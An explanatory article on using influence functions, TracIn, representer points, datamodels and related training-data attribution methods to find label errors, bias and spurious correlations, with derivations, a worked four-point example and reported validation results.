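# Using example-based explanations to find bias, label errors and misclassification patterns in training data

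## Training-set faults and what it means to explain a prediction by examples

An example-based explanation of a machine-learning model's prediction lists the training examples that pushed the model towards or away from that prediction. People use these lists to understand the model and to check its training data for wrong labels, accidental patterns and groups with few examples. In *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers*, Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024) consider the approach particularly useful for models whose internal features mean nothing to people, because a person can still compare one picture or message with another.

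### Labels, losses and mistakes

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, an email or a row of a table, to one of several classes. Its developers start with a training set, a collection of inputs each labeled with a class. They then adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the outputs fit the labels.

The loss measures how badly the model fits one example. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label. If the label is "cat", the loss is about 0.1 when the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 when it gives a probability of 0.1. The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter, equal to the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training moves the parameters in small steps against the gradient. Every training example contributes its own gradient, so every example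 can affect the finished model. The textbook chapter *Influential Instances* compares this to estimating a city's average income from ten passers-by, where one very rich person can greatly shift the result.

A misclassification is a prediction that differs from the true class. In practice, people compare the prediction with the label of a test example, and that label can be wrong too. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets. So it makes sense to rule out a bad test label before searching the training set for the cause of a mistake.

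Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, give a simple example from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, in which their network mistook a 4 for a 2. They computed influence scores, which estimate how much the model's output on one case would change if one training example had more or less weight. The ten highest-ranking training images included six 2s that resembled the misread digit and three 4s. The 2s are supporting examples, which made the model more confident in its wrong prediction, and the 4s are opposing examples, which made it less confident. (Jørgensen and colleagues call the 2s "harmful" and the 4s "helpful" because they measure against the true class.) Nothing suggests that the 2s were mislabelled. A training example that supports a mistake is worth investigating, but there may be nothing wrong with it.

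### What can be wrong with a training set

Label noise means wrong labels. It is uniform if examples from every class are equally likely to be mislabeled and every wrong label is equally likely. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides, 2025) expresses this with a flip probability ε. With C classes, a true label changes to each of the other labels with probability ε/(C − 1). For ten digits and ε = 0.18, a true 3 keeps its label 82% of the time and becomes each of the other digits 2% of the time.

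Label noise is class-dependent when some confusions are more likely than others. In an example from Northcutt and colleagues, an annotator is more likely to label a dog "coyote" than "car". Such noise is more dangerous for a classifier than scattered errors, because the classifier can learn consistent errors as a rule, while scattered errors partly cancel out. Myrtakis and colleagues cite earlier work in which class-dependent noise at a 20% rate lowered test accuracy by up to about 20%.

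Label bias against a group arises when wrong labels affect that group more than others. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of medical records from patients with poor access to care, where a missing diagnosis is recorded as "healthy". Annotators can also cause label bias without making outright mistakes. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) counts systematic differences in annotation style between demographic groups as label bias. The bias depends on group membership, which the labels may not record. Experiments sometimes use a class to represent the group. Jørgensen and colleagues let the class "9" in a two-digit dataset stand for the disadvantaged group and relabelled 20% of the 9s as 4s, which in effect tests class-dependent noise.

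A training set can mislead a model even if every label is right. This can happen through a spurious correlation, in which a feature goes with a label in the training data but does not determine it. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which vary together because both follow the moon, although altering the tide would not change the light. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), a study of 124 such correlations in image-and-text models, includes a case in which a model judged a person to be wet because they were near a lake. The fault is in the collection rather than in any single photograph of a wet swimmer, so correcting individual records may not remove it.

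Training data can also underrepresent a group or leave it out. In Fitzpatrick17k, a dataset of skin conditions used by Ceccon and colleagues, 86% of the images show light skin. A model can do well on average over such data and badly on dark skin, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Across seven datasets, Ceccon and colleagues found that underrepresentation led to less discrimination than is usually assumed, and that label bias mattered more. Missing groups are particularly hard to find with example-based explanations, which can list only examples that exist. A reader has to infer the gap, for instance when the supporting examples for a dark-skinned patient all show light skin.

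Finally, anomalous inputs are examples that do not belong with the rest of the data, such as photographs of clothing in a set of digits. *Influential Instances* distinguishes an outlier, which lies far from the other data (such as a newborn weighing 5 kg), from an influential example, whose removal changes the trained model considerably. An example can be both, but it is not influential just because it is far from the other data.

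### Influential examples, neighbours and prototypes

Researchers use "example-based explanation" for more kinds of methods than the opening definition suggests. *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey by Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), covers several, three of which matter for inspecting data.

Influential training examples are those whose absence would have changed the model's output. They fit the definition directly because the method gives the size of each example's effect and whether it supported or opposed the prediction.

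Nearest neighbours are the training examples most similar to the case in question. Distances between raw pixels describe the data but reveal little about the model, so many methods measure distance in the model's internal representation, typically the values in its last hidden layer. Two images are then close if the network processes them alike. The reader still has to guess which features make them similar. Poché and colleagues give the example of two objects that are both red and round, where a person may notice the colour while the model relies on the shape.

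Prototypes are examples that summarize a whole class or dataset, and they do not depend on any one prediction. A clustering method might pick five photographs that together show how huskies usually look.

Influential examples are better suited to finding faults than nearest neighbours or prototypes, because an influence score depends on the example's label through its loss. A nearest-neighbour search compares inputs, so a wrong label does not by itself move an example up the list. Prototypes come from the dense, typical parts of the data, where an isolated error is unlikely to sit. But the same dependence on loss can make influential examples useful for cleaning a dataset and poor at explaining a particular prediction. Nematov and colleagues found that influence methods returned the same few ambiguous, high-loss training images for many different predictions, and *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based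 Explanation Method* (2021) likewise notes that these methods tend to return outliers.

Explanations that highlight input features, such as those in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), keep the trained model fixed and show which words or image regions a prediction depends on. Example-based explanations treat the model as a product of its training set, so they point to records that someone can correct.

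### From a prediction to a changed training set

An inspection begins by choosing which predictions to explain, either a single puzzling mistake or a whole batch. Jørgensen and colleagues also averaged each training example's score over all the misclassified test cases to find examples that were repeatedly harmful.

The next step is to score the training examples. The most direct method is leave-one-out retraining, which trains the model again without one example and measures what changes. *Influential Instances* calculates that if training takes a day, repeating this for each of 1,000 examples takes almost three years. Practical methods therefore estimate the effect of removing an example, usually from gradients.

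Someone then reads the examples at the top of the ranking. This is straightforward with photographs, but ten rows of numbers from a table may mean very little. For tables, the textbook chapter suggests fitting a small decision tree to describe what the influential rows have in common. In its example, which predicts the sex of penguins, the influential birds had deep bills.

A reader who suspects a fault has to change the data and retrain to see whether the change helped. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) describes the usual options, which are to delete the suspect examples, correct their labels, or keep the inputs and ignore the labels. The removal test gives a fair comparison by deleting the flagged examples, retraining, and comparing the result with deleting the same number at random. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*,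 Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran this test for a method that flags an example when its nearest other class fits better than its own label. Removing the flagged examples raised test accuracy by up to 47 percentage points, while removing the same number at random did not. Such a gain is good evidence that the flagged examples hurt the model, but showing whether each one was mislabelled requires a count of right and wrong flags.

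### Precision, recall and the inspection budget

Precision is the share of flagged examples that are faulty. Recall is the share of all faulty examples that the method flags. The inspection budget is the number of examples that people can check, and the share of faulty examples missed at that budget is one minus the recall.

Suppose a training set has 10,000 examples, of which 500 have wrong labels. A method ranks them all, and a team checks the top 500 and finds 300 errors. Precision is 60% (300 of the 500 examples checked). Recall is also 60% (300 of the 500 errors), so the team has missed 40% of the errors. If it checked the top 1,000, it might find 400 errors, which would lower precision to 40% and raise recall to 80%. Checking 1,000 examples at random would find about 50 errors and miss 90%.

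Precision and recall were equal at the smaller budget because the team checked exactly as many examples as there were errors. Pickler and colleagues use that budget as their standard, as do experiments that set the threshold from a known error rate and report an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In practice, teams don't know the number of errors in advance, so they have to choose a budget some other way.

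High recall is easy to achieve if precision doesn't matter. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) tried a baseline in which a person reviews every disagreement between an object detector and the existing annotations. It caught at least 98% of the label errors on each of four datasets, but its precision was between 0.4% and 2.1%. At 0.4%, the reviewer has to check about 250 candidates for each real error.

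### Planted and natural faults

All these measures require knowing which examples are faulty. That is not known for natural faults, the ones already in the data, so most experimenters plant faults in a dataset they assume is clean. Myrtakis and colleagues, for instance, keep an error table that records whether they altered each training example. They train on the altered data, rank the examples by score and compare the ranking with the table. Every fault described above can be planted, and *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) gives a recent method for adding both kinds of label noise.

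| Fault | How experimenters plant it | Source of the recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform label noise | Give 10–50% of examples a random other label | *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* |
| Class-dependent label noise | Change labels towards the classes that a reference classifier tends to confuse | *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* |
| Labelling bias | Turn a share of one group's positive labels negative | Ceccon and colleagues |
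| Spurious correlation | Select 20 photographs so that every wolf has snow behind it and no husky does | *Why Should I Trust You?* |
| Missing or thin group | Drop some or all of a group from the training set and keep it in the test set | Ceccon and colleagues |
| Anomalous inputs | Add clothing images to a digit dataset under a digit label | Myrtakis and colleagues |

The wolf in the snow has become a standard example of a classifier that learned the wrong thing. The experimenters made that classifier bad on purpose to see whether people would notice.

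Planted faults can be unrealistic. For example, people tend to make mistakes on hard cases, but random flips affect easy and hard cases alike. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) instead uses labels from imperfect rules of thumb, which are wrong where the rules conflict or cover the data poorly. The true labels are still available for scoring.

Building an answer key for natural faults takes a lot of human work. Penquitt and colleagues re-annotated four datasets, with at least 11 annotators judging the class of each object. This raised the number of annotated objects in KITTI, a dataset of street scenes, by 60%. Expert reviewers found that the new annotations still missed 4% to 12% of visible objects, depending on the dataset.

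Checking only the examples a method flags takes less work. Northcutt and colleagues showed each flagged example to five crowd workers, who confirmed 51% of the flags on average. This figure measures precision, but recall is unknown because nobody checked the unflagged examples. For the same reason, the 3.3% error rate is a lower bound. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) trains a detector on planted errors and then applies it to real ones, and it does not claim to have found them all either.

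In studies that test both planted and natural label errors, the natural ones have usually been harder to find. Pickler and colleagues benchmarked detectors that use losses and margins rather than influence scores. The best method missed about 7% of planted uniform errors in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, while the best methods in four settings with natural errors missed between 13% and 33%. Planted errors can also be hard to find. When the researchers swapped labels between fixed pairs of classes in the 100-class version of the dataset, the best method missed about 18%. Penquitt and colleagues found a similar gap in object detection, where methods that did well on planted errors did poorly on natural ones. All three methods they tested ranked the errors less well than simply sorting by the object detector's own confidence.

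## How training examples are scored as supporting or opposing a prediction

An influence function uses a single trained model to estimate the result of leave-one-out retraining. It uses calculus to estimate how the model's parameters would change if an example's weight in the training loss changed slightly. Statisticians developed this approach in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly for linear models and small datasets. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied it to neural networks, and most later scores either approximate that paper's formula or offer an alternative to it.

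### Deriving the influence function

L(z, θ) is the loss on an example z when the model has parameters θ, and R(θ) is the average loss over the n training examples. Training finds the parameters θ̂ that minimize R. The gradient of R is zero at θ̂, so the gradients of the individual examples, though usually not zero, sum to zero.

Now give one example z a little extra weight ε (here a weight, not the probability of a wrong label). Training would then minimise

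R(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

and would end at slightly different parameters, θ̂ + Δ. The gradient must be zero at this new minimum too:

∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0

Because Δ is small, the first term is roughly its value at the old minimum plus its rate of change times Δ. The value at the old minimum is zero, and the rate of change is the Hessian H, the table of second derivatives of R. In the second term ε is already small, so evaluating the gradient at the old parameters makes a negligible difference. This leaves

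HΔ + ε ∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0, and so Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Dividing by ε gives the influence of z on the parameters, which is −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

The last step applies the chain rule. If the parameters move by a small amount, the loss on a test case changes by the gradient of that loss times the movement. The influence of z on the test loss is therefore

I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Each example has weight 1/n in the training average, so removing it corresponds to ε = −1/n, and the predicted change in test loss is −I/n. The same method works for any other output that depends smoothly on the parameters, such as the score for one class.

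The derivation assumes that the training loss has a single minimum and curves upwards in every direction, and that training has reached that minimum. Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters meets these conditions, but deep networks do not, so their scores can differ from the results of retraining.

### The Hessian and the sign of the score

The Hessian has one row and one column for each parameter. Each entry is the rate at which one entry of the gradient changes as one parameter moves. The parameters respond to extra weight on z much as a spring responds to a force, stretching by the force divided by the stiffness. Here the force is the training example's gradient, and the stiffness comes from the whole training set. The extra weight moves the parameters a long way where the loss is nearly flat but barely moves them where it curves steeply, because even a small move there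 would worsen the fit to other examples.

In Koh and Liang's convention, a positive score means that giving the training example more weight would raise the test loss. They call such examples harmful and those with negative scores helpful. Whether a helpful example also supports the prediction depends on the label used in the test loss. If that label is the class the model predicted, examples with negative scores support the prediction and those with positive scores oppose it. If the label is the true class and the model was wrong, harmful examples are often ones that supported the mistake, such as the 2s that led the model to misread the 4.

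Switching the label reverses the sign of every score when there are two classes, but not necessarily when there are ten, because an example can lower the probabilities of both the true class and the predicted class by raising that of a third. The predicted class is therefore the safer label for explaining the prediction itself. Many later papers also drop the minus sign, so that a high score means helpful, and interpreting a ranking requires knowing which convention it uses.

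### A worked example with four points

Suppose the model is y = θx, with one parameter θ, and the loss is half the squared error. The training set contains (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (2, −2). The first three points lie on the line y = x, and the fourth is mislabeled and should be (2, 2). The test case is (1, 1).

Least squares gives θ = Σxy / Σx² = 10/18 = 0.556, well below the correct slope of 1. The second derivative of the loss on one example is x², so the mean Hessian is (1 + 4 + 9 + 4)/4 = 4.5. The gradient for one example is (θx − y)x. The model predicts 0.556 on the test case, which gives a loss of 0.099 and a gradient of −0.444. The gradient for the wrong point is (1.11 + 2) × 2 = 6.22, and its influence is −(−0.444 × 6.22)/4.5 = +0.61.

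| Training example | Gradient | Influence on test loss | Predicted change if removed | True change if removed | Self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −0.44 | −0.04 | +0.011 | +0.012 | 0.04 |
| (2, 2) | −1.78 | −0.18 | +0.044 | +0.064 | 0.70 |
| (3, 3) | −4.00 | −0.40 | +0.099 | +0.296 | 3.56 |
| (2, −2) | +6.22 | +0.61 | −0.154 | −0.099 | 8.60 |

All four influences have the correct sign, since the three good points pull the prediction towards 1 and the wrong point pulls it away. Apart from rounding, the influences add up to zero because the training gradients cancel at the minimum.

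The formula is less accurate about the sizes of the changes. It predicts that removing the wrong point will lower the test loss by 0.154, but the loss is only 0.099 before removal and cannot fall below zero. Most of this error comes from the last step of the derivation, which treats the test loss as a straight line although it flattens out near its minimum. The formula estimates the parameter more accurately, giving θ = 0.90 after removal when the true value is 1. Recomputing the test loss at θ = 0.90 gives a change of −0.094.

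For (3, 3), the formula's estimate is too low by a factor of three. That point contributes half of the curvature (9 of the 18 units of x²), but the formula keeps the curvature fixed when the point is removed. Both errors are large here because each point is a quarter of the data. In a training set of thousands, removing one example usually changes much less.

The last column gives each example's self-influence, calculated by using the same example in both places in the formula. People normally drop the minus sign, which leaves the squared gradient divided by the Hessian. The mislabeled point ranks first, which is why people use self-influence to look for wrong labels. But (3, 3) ranks second even though its label is correct. Its input is the largest of the four, so an error in θ produces a larger error in its prediction and a larger gradient.

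### Computing the scores without inverting the Hessian

Dividing by the Hessian is trivial when a model has one parameter, but with p parameters the Hessian is a p × p matrix that has to be inverted. Building it from n examples takes on the order of np² operations, and inverting it takes on the order of p³. A network with a million parameters, which is small by current standards, has a Hessian with a trillion entries.

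Koh and Liang compute s = H⁻¹∇L(z_test) once for each test case. Each training example then needs only its own gradient and a dot product with s. They find s using Hessian-vector products, which avoid storing the full matrix H. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along the direction v, and standard software can calculate it in about the time it takes to compute a gradient.

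A simple procedure called LiSSA turns these products into an estimate of the inverse. Starting from r₀ = v, it repeats

rⱼ = v + (I − αH) rⱼ₋₁

where I is the identity matrix and α is a step size small enough for the sequence to settle. The result, multiplied by α, approaches H⁻¹v. In the four-point example, v = −0.444 and H = 4.5. With α = 0.1 the sequence runs −0.444, −0.689, −0.823, −0.897 and settles at −0.988. Multiplying by 0.1 gives −0.0988, the same as −0.444/4.5, although no step divided by 4.5.

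On large datasets, each step can estimate H from one randomly chosen example or a small batch. Koh and Liang used ten repeats of 5,000 steps for a logistic regression on 55,000 MNIST digits, and their results closely matched leave-one-out retraining. With a single repeat, the estimates were noisier but still identified the most influential examples.

*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) explains that developers usually stop training a neural network before the loss reaches a minimum. The Hessian H may then have directions of negative or zero curvature, and its inverse may be meaningless or may not exist. The usual remedy is to replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix G, an approximation that never has negative curvature, and add a small constant λ to its diagonal. Adding λ is called damping, and in the spring comparison it sets a minimum stiffness.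 If λ is much larger than the curvature, dividing by G + λI is almost the same as dividing everything by λ, and the ranking depends only on the dot products of the gradients.

### Why influence and similarity can disagree

The simplest alternative is a nearest-neighbour search, which ranks training examples by the distance ‖φ(x) − φ(x_test)‖, where φ(x) is the raw input or the network's internal representation of it. This requires at most one pass through the network for each training example and no gradients. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of retrieval but explicitly makes no claim that the retrieved texts caused the output.

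In the four-point example, (2, 2) and (2, −2) have the same input, so they are equally near the test case, but one improves the prediction and the other worsens it the most.

Koh and Liang made the comparison precise with a logistic regression that tells 1s from 7s. Let each label y be +1 or −1, and let p be the probability that the model gives to an example's own label. The influence formula then becomes

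I = −y_test · y · (1 − p_test) · (1 − p) · x_testᵀ H⁻¹ x

The similarity between two image vectors of equal length can be measured by their dot product, x_test · x. The influence formula also includes the labels, the factor 1 − p and the inverse Hessian.

The factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to an example's label, gives more weight to examples that the model fits badly. The factor is 0.01 when p is 0.99 and 0.90 when p is 0.10, so a mislabelled image can outrank a much closer image with a correct label. When Koh and Liang left this factor out, they overestimated the influence of many images that the model already fitted well.

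Leaving out the inverse Hessian caused a different error. Pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images is never negative. Without the inverse Hessian, every training 7 therefore appeared to help with a test 7 and every training 1 appeared to hurt, although many of the 7s were harmful. Koh and Liang show one that the model treats as quite unlike the test image, so training on it lowered the predicted probability that the test image was a 7. Ranking training images by distance would place this one far down the list without showing that it was harmful.

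How closely influence follows similarity also depends on the model. Koh and Liang trained two classifiers on 900 images of dogs and 900 of fish, then examined a test image of a fish that both classified correctly. One classifier was a support vector machine that compares raw pixels. Its influence scores shrank as pixel distance from the test image grew, and nearby fish mostly helped the prediction while nearby dogs mostly hurt it. The other was Inception v3, a pretrained image network in which they trained only the last layer. Its scores were much less related to pixel distance, and some of the most helpful training images for recognising the fish were of dogs.

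### TracIn: adding up the effects of training steps

TracIn, introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020), avoids the Hessian by tracking how training steps change the test loss. A step on example z with step size η moves the parameters by −η∇L(z). To a first approximation, this lowers the test loss by η∇L(z) · ∇L(z_test), so the step helps the test case if the two gradients point the same way and hurts it if they point in opposite directions. The example's influence is the sum of these effects over every step that used it.

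Replaying each step would take too long, so the practical version uses checkpoints, copies of the parameters saved at intervals during training:

TracIn(z, z_test) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L(z, θᵢ) · ∇L(z_test, θᵢ)

Here θᵢ are the parameters at checkpoint i. A positive score means the example lowered the test loss, the reverse of Koh and Liang's convention. Garima and colleagues call examples with positive scores proponents and those with negative scores opponents.

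TracIn measures how much each training example contributed to the fall in test loss during training. In the idealised version, which uses one example per step and measures the actual change in loss, the contributions of all the examples add up to the total fall. Leave-one-out retraining instead measures what changes when an example is removed. If the training set contains two identical photographs, removing one may change nothing because the other has the same effect. Leave-one-out retraining would then rate both as unimportant, while TracIn scores each by the change in loss at the steps that used it.

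The choice of checkpoints can change which training points have the strongest effect, as the four-point example shows. If training starts at θ = 0, the gradient products there are 1, 4, 9 and −4, so the correct point (3, 3) has by far the strongest effect. At the end of training, with θ = 0.556, the products are 0.20, 0.79, 1.78 and −2.77, and the wrong point has the strongest effect. The signs stay the same, but the order by size changes because the errors are all large early in training, while the error that remains later is concentrated in points that don't fit the rest of the data.

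Garima and colleagues recommend checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily, because once it levels off, the gradients are tiny and add little to the scores. On MNIST, a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the last checkpoint did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

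TracIn requires one gradient per training example per checkpoint. This takes much less computation than an inverse Hessian, but the total grows quickly with more checkpoints and training runs. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) reports TracIn scores for a language task called QNLI from 20 training runs with five checkpoints each, or 100 gradients for every example scored. The method also requires saved checkpoints, which often weren't kept for a model already in use.

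### Representer points: splitting a prediction into similarities

Representer points divide the model's output into one contribution per training example. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, consider only the last layer, which multiplies the network's features f by a set of weights to produce a score for each class. They train that layer with a penalty of λ times its squared weights. At the minimum, the pull of the penalty exactly balances the pull of the training examples, so the weights are a sum of the examples' features. It follows that

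score for the test case = Σᵢ αᵢ (fᵢ · f_test), where αᵢ = −(1/2λn) × (the derivative of the loss on example i with respect to its own score)

Each training example's contribution to a class's score is its similarity to the test example, fᵢ · f_test, multiplied by a weight that is large when the model fits example i badly. A positive contribution raises the score and a negative one lowers it, so examples with positive contributions to the predicted class support the prediction, and those with negative contributions oppose it.

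In the four-point example, a penalty with λ = 0.25 shrinks θ from 0.556 to 0.5, which is also the prediction for x = 1. The four training points contribute 0.25, 1.00, 2.25 and −3.00, which add up to exactly 0.5. These contributions describe how the trained weights are composed. They do not mean that the prediction would rise by 3 without the wrong point, because retraining would change the other contributions.

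The main advantage of representer values is speed. In Yeh and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, scoring every training image for one test image took 0.1 seconds, after about seven seconds of preparation, while influence functions took 267 seconds on average. For more than 30% of the test images, influence functions also gave every training image a score of exactly zero. This can happen because influence depends on the gradient of the loss, which can vanish when the model is very confident, whereas representer values depend on the layer's activations.

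*Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation* (Sui, Wu and Sanner, 2021) describes two serious drawbacks. The penalty changes the model, so the method explains a slightly different network from the one people wanted to understand, and a different λ can produce a different list. Even if the order stays the same, the sizes of the contributions may mean little. In the four-point example, cutting λ to 0.025 moves the prediction only from 0.50 to 0.55, but the contribution of the wrong point grows from −3 to −31.

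The second drawback is worse for anyone investigating a particular mistake. Sui and colleagues found that test images assigned to the same class received nearly identical lists of training examples, because the weights αᵢ outweighed the differences in similarity. Four different CIFAR-10 test images had the same top three training images, in the same order. Sui and colleagues' variant brings back an inverse Hessian, which reduces the dominance of badly fitted examples and gives each test image its own list.

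### Datamodels: learning the effect of the training set from many runs

Datamodels estimate the effects by experiment. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained networks on many random subsets of a dataset and recorded each network's output on the test case. They then fitted a linear regression that predicts this output from a list of ones and zeros showing which examples were in the subset:

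predicted output = w₀ + w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₙbₙ

Here bᵢ is 1 if example i was included and 0 if not. The weight wᵢ estimates how much including example i changes the output, averaged over many possible training sets. The output is the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so a positive weight means the example helps the model get the case right. A penalty on the weights sets most of them to zero, on the assumption that most training images are irrelevant to a given test image.

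The four points in the worked example form six pairs. Models fitted to the three pairs without the wrong point all predict 1 for x = 1. Models fitted to the three pairs with it predict −0.6, 0 and 0.38, an average of −0.07, so a regression over these six runs gives the wrong point a negative weight. The average prediction is 0.79 with (3, 3) and 0.13 without it, so that point gets a positive weight. This calculation uses no gradient or Hessian and doesn't assume that the change is small.

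For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks, each on a random half of the data. Each network took 17 seconds to train on one graphics processor, so a machine with eight could train them all in about a week. Predicted and actual margins on new random subsets had a correlation above 0.99, even though the method ignores the contents of the images and treats training as a simple sum. The same networks can be used for every test case, so explaining 10,000 predictions takes little more computation than explaining one.

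A datamodel describes the average behavior of networks that a training procedure produces from different random starting points, so it may miss a mistake that arises only in the deployed network. But most teams will find the method too expensive to use in the first place.

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) is a faster substitute for datamodels. It treats the network as if it were a linear model whose inputs are the network's own gradients, compresses those gradients with random projections, and applies a known leave-one-out formula for logistic regression. Averaged over a handful of trained networks, it matched the accuracy of datamodels in a hundredth to a thousandth of the computing time.

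Li, Le and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* that TRAK and the other gradient scores all multiply the gradient for the test case by a matrix and then by the gradient for the training example. The identity matrix gives the dot product that TracIn uses at a checkpoint, while an estimate of the inverse curvature gives TRAK or an influence function.

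### EK-FAC and gradient cosine similarity on large models

Two of these gradient scores are regularly used on large language models. They are the influence function with a Hessian approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) and the cosine similarity between gradients.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest earlier application had been to models with 300 million. The approximation first treats the layers as independent, so the Hessian splits into one block per layer. Each block is still huge, since a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, and so its block has a trillion entries.

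For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the gradient at each position in a text is the product of the inputs and the gradients at the outputs. EK-FAC therefore estimates two matrices that are much smaller than the full curvature matrix, one for how the inputs vary together and one for how the output gradients do. Each has about a million entries. Together, they determine a set of directions in the space of the layer's weights, and EK-FAC measures the curvature along each direction from data. It then divides by the measured curvature plus the damping constant, which replaces the thousands of steps that LiSSA may need.

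EK-FAC is fitted once and reused for every later query. Grosse and colleagues found it about as accurate as LiSSA and orders of magnitude faster. They still had to compute a gradient for every training text they considered. To save time, they shared those gradients among dozens of queries or used a keyword filter to choose candidates, so they could have missed influential texts elsewhere in the training data.

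EK-FAC is still a standard method for computing influence scores. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) uses it for all its scores, and *dattri-LLM* (2026), a software library for scoring training data, includes it alongside newer methods.

Gradient cosine similarity leaves out the curvature and divides the dot product of the two gradients by their lengths:

cos(z, z_test) = ∇L(z) · ∇L(z_test) / (‖∇L(z)‖ ‖∇L(z_test)‖)

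The result lies between −1 and 1 and measures only whether the two examples push the parameters in the same direction. This addresses a weakness of the plain dot product, which *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes exaggerates the influence of a few outliers with very large gradients. Garima and colleagues had encountered the same problem and removed misclassified training examples from their lists to make the patterns clearer.

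Dividing by the gradient's length also removes information that helps in checking labels, since a large gradient often indicates a wrong label. In the four-point example, the cosines are 1, 1, 1 and −1. They show which point pulls in the wrong direction, but not that it pulls hardest.

Cosine similarity needs one gradient per example from a single copy of the model, so the main burden is storage. An uncompressed gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), which scores documents by how closely their gradients align with those of a target set, stores 64 numbers per layer for each document. It builds on a compression method that has been used to compute gradient scores for models with 70 billion parameters.

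These scores can still miss the relevant documents. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught invented facts to a language model with four billion parameters, so they knew which documents had taught each fact. When one document taught each fact, EK-FAC recovered it 70% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, it recovered 45% of them. Cosine similarity and the plain dot product stayed below 35% throughout. A keyword search did well in every setting, helped by the distinctive words in the invented facts.

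The factor 1 − p in Koh and Liang's formula is part of the cause. Once the model has learned a fact, it predicts the crucial word with high confidence, so that word's gradient is close to zero. The document's score is then mostly noise from its other words. Yu and colleagues removed the factor and averaged only the ten highest-scoring words or word fragments in each document. In one setting, these changes raised the share of correct documents recovered by the plain dot product from 1% to 100%. The factor moves mislabelled examples to the top of a ranking, but it can also make correct examples hard to find when the model has learned them well.

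## How closely the scores match what retraining does

Researchers check influence scores by comparing the predicted changes in test loss with the changes measured by leave-one-out retraining. They summarize the agreement over many examples as a correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and near 0 when there is no relationship. Pearson correlation uses the sizes of the changes, while Spearman correlation uses only their order, which matters more to someone reading a ranked list.

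### Early tests on small models

Koh and Liang took the 500 training images with the most influence on one misread MNIST digit and retrained a logistic regression model without each image in turn. The scores closely matched the effects of retraining, as one would expect for a model whose loss has a single minimum.

Koh and Liang then tested a convolutional network, which recognises images by applying the same small filters across the whole picture. They gave it only 2,616 parameters and trained it on a tenth of MNIST because repeated retraining took so long. It had not reached a minimum after 500,000 training steps, so they added damping. For the 100 most influential images, the Pearson correlation between the scores and the effects of retraining was 0.86.

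This was encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. The most influential images should have the largest effects, which are the easiest to measure. Koh and Liang also continued training from the network's existing parameters for another 30,000 steps, so the retrained network probably stayed close to the original. Someone who cleans a dataset and trains a new model usually starts from random parameters.

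### Weaker results in deep networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, repeated the comparison on progressively larger networks. They began with a small network trained on Iris, a table of flower measurements, because they could compute its exact Hessian. With one hidden layer of five units, the Spearman correlation was 0.97 with weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and 0.51 without it. In another comparison, widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. The correlation was also lower for deeper networks. Their loss curved more sharply, which makes an approximation based on small changes less accurate.

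The experiments on image networks used two test images per network, one with the highest loss and one with the median loss. Each of the 40 most influential training images was removed in turn, and the network was retrained from its existing parameters. On MNIST with weight decay, the Pearson correlation between the scores and the effects of retraining for the highest-loss image was 0.95 in a small network like Koh and Liang's and 0.24 in the 50-layer ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, the correlation for ResNet-50 was 0.46.

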